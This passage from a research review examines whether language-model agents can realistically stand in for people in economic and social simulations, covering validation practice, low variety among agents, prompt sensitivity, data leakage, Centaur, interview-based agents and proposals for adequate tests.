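The evidence comes from one young platform that pays in credits and was created by the first author, Lei Zhenbing. He and his co-author disclose this conflict of interest and have published part of the data. The mismatch between the platform's listed and actual rewards also continued. From 28 November, observers found that it was crediting every type of step with the same base reward of 100, while its rules page still listed different rewards for each. An agent-based model built from the published rules of such an economy would give its agents the wrong incentives, and the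 modeller would have to check actual payments to discover the error.

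## Whether language-model agents behave like people

A modeller who uses a language model in place of people has to judge it by its behaviour, because it has billions of parameters and no explicit rule to read. In a model like Lengnick's, anyone can read the pricing rule and ask whether real firms follow it.

### How studies justify their agents

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam review 35 studies in which language-model agents interact and imitate human social behaviour, most often in conversation, group behaviour or the spread of information. In 22 of the studies, the main evidence of realism was subjective, and in 15 it was the only evidence. Typically the researchers, or people they hired online, judged whether the agents seemed believable. In some studies, the researchers used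 another language model to judge this.

About half of the studies made some objective comparison, usually with human data, but some compared the wrong thing. For example, showing that simulated posts are written in a realistic style doesn't help much if the simulation is supposed to explain how people share posts.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the old problems of agent-based models worse. Nobody can trace why a prompt led to a particular decision, and the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Language models also tend to reduce social groups to stereotypes. They can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training text, which are often the ones a modeller most wants to simulate.

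Most of the studies relied on a single run, partly because of cost. In one of the review's examples, a run with 100 agents costs $5 with a cheap model and $100 with a better one. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs of each combination, takes 1,000 runs. The review puts the cost at half a million dollars for the better model, but at its own price of $100 per run, the total is $100,000.

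Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations currently seem to offer neither theoretical insight nor empirical findings. This is a fair challenge to simulations of households, investors and depositors, but it is too sweeping to cover Fish and colleagues' simulated sellers, which represent pricing software and don't need to behave like people.

### Too little variety

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, examined 21 prominent studies, including EconAgent, *Homo silicus* and Lopez-Lira's stock market. The July 2026 version of their paper reports that 14 of the studies compared their agents with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked how much the agents differed from one another. Seven of those nine found less variation among agents than among people, and the other two did not claim that the variation was humanlike.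 EconAgent's designers checked only averages.

One of the seven used a game in which the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people, such as 33 and 50, but chose the numbers in between much less often.

A lack of variety can reverse a result even when the average is right. Suppose each of 100 depositors withdraws once a certain number of others have done so, and that number is different for each depositor, from 0 to 99. The depositor at 0 withdraws unprompted, which leads the depositor at 1 to withdraw, and so on until everyone has withdrawn. If the numbers instead run from 40 to 59, the average is still 49.5, but nobody withdraws because everyone is waiting for at least 40 others.

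Some questions are less sensitive to how much the agents vary. Wu and colleagues cite a version of Schelling's neighbourhood model in which language-model agents still became segregated even though they were fairly similar. They recommend that researchers check variation when their question depends on it, and otherwise study only broad patterns.

The likely cause is that language models learn to predict probable text, so common views displace rare ones in their output. Assigning a persona doesn't reliably solve this, because the model may produce a caricature of a socialist or a pensioner.

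### Wording, settings and versions

In Itkin's simulated economies, a few words about inflation could make the Phillips curve disappear. The model's settings also affect the results. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The standard deviation of their estimates of the agents' biases was less than 15% of the average at temperatures up to 0.7, but more than 30% at 1.0.

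They also compared GPT-4 with the later GPT-4o and found a correlation of more than 0.85 between the two sets of estimates. This is only partly reassuring, because the correlation would be perfect even if every bias had doubled. Wu and colleagues report that when Bisbee and co-authors gave ChatGPT the same survey prompt at different times, the distribution of answers changed. A researcher who uses a commercial model may therefore be unable to repeat an experiment a year later.

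*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to test the robustness of their simulations before drawing scientific conclusions from them. Practice is improving, at least among prominent studies. Wu and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 studies they examined had varied something, such as the prompt or the model, although nine of those did so only partly.

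### Remembering the answer

A language model was probably trained on many textbooks and papers that describe how people play the ultimatum game. If a simulated player offers half the money, it may be repeating a published result, in which case it would make the same offer even if real people's reasons for offering half no longer applied. Researchers call this data leakage. It also affects tests on historical events, as in the EconAgent simulation, where unemployment surged when the prompt mentioned March 2020.

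Even with names and dates removed, a model may recognise the episode from the remaining details. Neither review measures how much of the apparent realism comes from memory, and outsiders cannot check the training text of most commercial models.

Yee and Koh invented all their companies, prices and news stories so that models could not recall particular shares. A model could still recognise a familiar type of question, so they also wrote scenarios in which the stereotypical answer was wrong. In the scenarios that tested whether agents gave too much weight to a good story about a company, every model failed more than 85% of the time.

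### Too rational, or too agreeable

The language-model traders in Henning and colleagues' experiment priced a share far more accurately than people did. Yee and Koh report a general "rationality bias" across four models, but they prompted their baseline agents to act as an analytical investor who decides by expected value, which weakens the evidence that the bias comes from the models themselves.

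Evidence on whether language models are too agreeable is contradictory. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Fontana and co-authors in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with opponents who defected up to 30% of the time. People are much less forgiving. But Llama 3 was more exploitative, and in experiments by Akata and co-authors, language models never cooperated again after being betrayed. In a third study, most models greedily used up a shared resource. Since only some models are too nice, and only in some games, a modeller can't apply the same correction every time.

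### Centaur

All these agents came from general-purpose models. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained specifically on human choices. The training data came from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing.

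The table shows the typical probability, calculated from the paper's scores, that each model gave to the choice a person made. Psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Known task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
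| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the extra training | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also did well on economic games it had not been trained on.

In these tests, Centaur saw the person's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. An agent in a simulated economy has only its own earlier choices to go on, so small errors can build up. Binz and colleagues tried this harder version on three tasks. In one, Centaur scored an average of 54.1 points (standard deviation 2.89), while people scored 52.8 (standard deviation 2.90). In another, it reproduced the mixture of learning styles found among people, so language models need not lack variety.

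*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour well but does not accept the theoretical claims made for it. Friedman and Simon had a similar dispute in economics. Friedman judged models by their predictions, while Simon wanted realistic assumptions about how people decide. The dispute matters most to modellers when a new policy changes people's behaviour. Centaur was also trained entirely on psychology experiments, which are a poor guide to rare decisions such as choosing a mortgage.

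### Agents built from interviews

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and co-authors tried to imitate particular people with language-model agents. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the model one person's transcript at a time. The agents matched about 69% of their counterparts' answers to a long social survey. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81% of their own earlier answers, so the agents did about 85% as well as the people themselves. The match was weaker in economic games, with a correlation of about 0.66.

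This study is probably the best evidence that a language model can represent an individual, and basing the agents on a sample of real people also makes them varied. But the agents never interacted, which is why Larooij and Törnberg left the study out of their review. Nobody yet knows whether a thousand such agents would trade or panic as the people they represent would.

### Adjusting the biases

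An approach that takes fewer resources is to measure an agent's biases and adjust them with a prompt. Yee and Koh measured eight biases in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the four they considered most successful.

| Bias | Measure | Rational prompt | Biased prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Weight on a loss relative to an equal gain | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
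| Herding | Share who follow the crowd | 61% | 90% | 70% |
| Extrapolation | Share of the latest change that agents expect to repeat | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Anchoring | Correlation between an arbitrary number and the agent's estimate | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Prompts change these biases, but the biased prompts overshoot the human values by 29% to 56%. Yee and Koh place all four in their top category, even though they define it as within 20% of the human value. For the first three, the human value lies between the results of the two prompts, so a milder prompt might reach it. Mixing 60% loss-averse agents with 40% rational ones would also give an average of 2.25, but no single agent would resemble a typical person. A prompt also strengthened the disposition effect, from 0.06 to 0.21, but people score 1.60 on the same measure. Yee and Koh attribute this gap to the models' lack of emotional attachment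 to what they own.

Yee and Koh then put the extrapolation figure, *θ*, into a simulated asset market whose traders are formulas, not language models. Half the traders expect the share's value to stay the same, and half expect a fraction *θ* of its latest change to repeat. Yee and Koh report that simulated returns tend to continue for some months and later reverse, as in American share prices. The short-term correlation is 0.12 with the human value of *θ*, 0.18 with the language model's, and 0.14 in real data, so even on these figures the published human estimate came slightly closer to the real data.

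A bigger problem is that the paper's equations produce an immediate reversal and no continuation. They make the price the average of the two forecasts (up to a constant factor). Suppose *θ* is 0.6 and the value rises once, by 1. The price then rises by 1.3, because half the traders expect a further 0.6. In the next period the value doesn't change, those traders drop their extra forecast, and the price falls by 0.3. Unless the program contains something the equations leave out, the market can't support the claim that the adjusted biases have realistic effects.

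Rajan and Ruaño found that their attempts to tune the language model made their simulated depositors less realistic, so they used the model without further training.

### Investors who should change their minds

Traders in many older models, such as Franke and Westerhoff's, switch between strategies. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models switch for the reasons theory gives. Their 32 agents traded five American shares at real 2024 prices and could switch between fundamental and technical trading every ten trading days. The prompts gave each of four traits to half the agents, so that every combination of traits was represented.

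| Trait | Expected behaviour | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Sticking with a style after poor returns | 4 of 4 |
| Herding | Moving to the more popular style | 1 of 4 (Qwen) |
| Sensitivity to wealth gaps | Moving to the style that would have earned more | 1 of 4 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Moving to fundamentals when prices look wrong | 0 of 4 |

The two single passes may be luck, since about one of 16 tests at the 5% level would succeed by chance, and both were narrow. Agents that followed written rules passed all four tests, which shows that the tests can detect the behaviour. This is only weak evidence for the rules, however, because modellers had based them on the same theory as the tests.

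The experiment compares the models only with theory, so it doesn't measure how far they differ from real investors. It does show that the models often ignored parts of their personas, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to create a varied market by writing varied prompts.

### Bad settings or a missing behaviour

When a simulation doesn't match the data, the modeller must decide whether to adjust its settings or redesign it. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, propose running each design with many settings and measuring several kinds of error. They keep every result that no other setting beats on every measure. These results form a frontier, which shows the best the design can do. If even the frontier is far from the data, more tuning probably won't help.

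A test of the method simulated 12,278 people leaving a stadium after a graduation ceremony, using video from 2025 and 2026. In the conventional model, everyone walks to the nearest exit. Its error in the crowd's direction was between 1.15 and 1.47 for all 512 settings, on a scale where 0 means the right direction and 1 means at right angles to it. Changing the walking speed or delay could not fix this, because the model gave people no destination other than the nearest exit.

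When GPT-6 Luna chose the destinations, the best error fell to 0.82, but the count of people in the area at each moment became less accurate. The old model had partly matched that count by accident, because traffic jams at the nearest exits kept people from leaving. Zhao and colleagues then let families gather for photographs before leaving. This reduced the error in the count by a median of 276 people compared with the previous version, but made the directions somewhat less accurate.

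The study tested only 16 settings of each language-model version, once each, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But the reasoning also applies to economics. EconAgent has no firms, so no prompt could make it produce people who want a job and can't find one.

### What an adequate test would contain

Suppose a regulator wants to use simulated depositors to choose a limit for deposit insurance. The four kinds of validation would require the following.

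The depositors' balances, insurance and contacts should come from records, not from a language model's description of a typical customer. Their personas should vary as much as the bank's real customers do.

**Processes.** The agents should make the same decisions as people did in experiments run after the language model's training ended. The modeller should compare the average and spread of decisions and, above all, how decisions change when insurance changes. The results should hold across several prompt wordings and language models. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls for evidence on agents, mechanisms and overall outcomes, and the traffic jams at the stadium show why a good overall outcome isn't enough.

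The simulation should reproduce the timing and size of withdrawals in past bank runs, across many random seeds and with names and details disguised. The modeller should also replace the language model with a simple formula. If the formula fits equally well, as it did for the order of failures in Rajan and Ruaño's model, the fit is no evidence that the language model is realistic. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a simulation of AI companies and their regulators and funders, whose decisions can come from either a language model or simple rules, but it presents the results only as hypotheses.

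**Forecasts.** The modeller fixes the prompts, settings and model version, publishes a prediction, and waits for the outcome. This is the only one of the four tests that fully rules out leakage, because an outcome that hasn't happened yet can't be in the training data. The test is slow, and a commercial model may change in the meantime, so a model with downloadable weights is safer. Zhao and colleagues plan a test of this kind for their crowd at the 2027 graduation ceremony.
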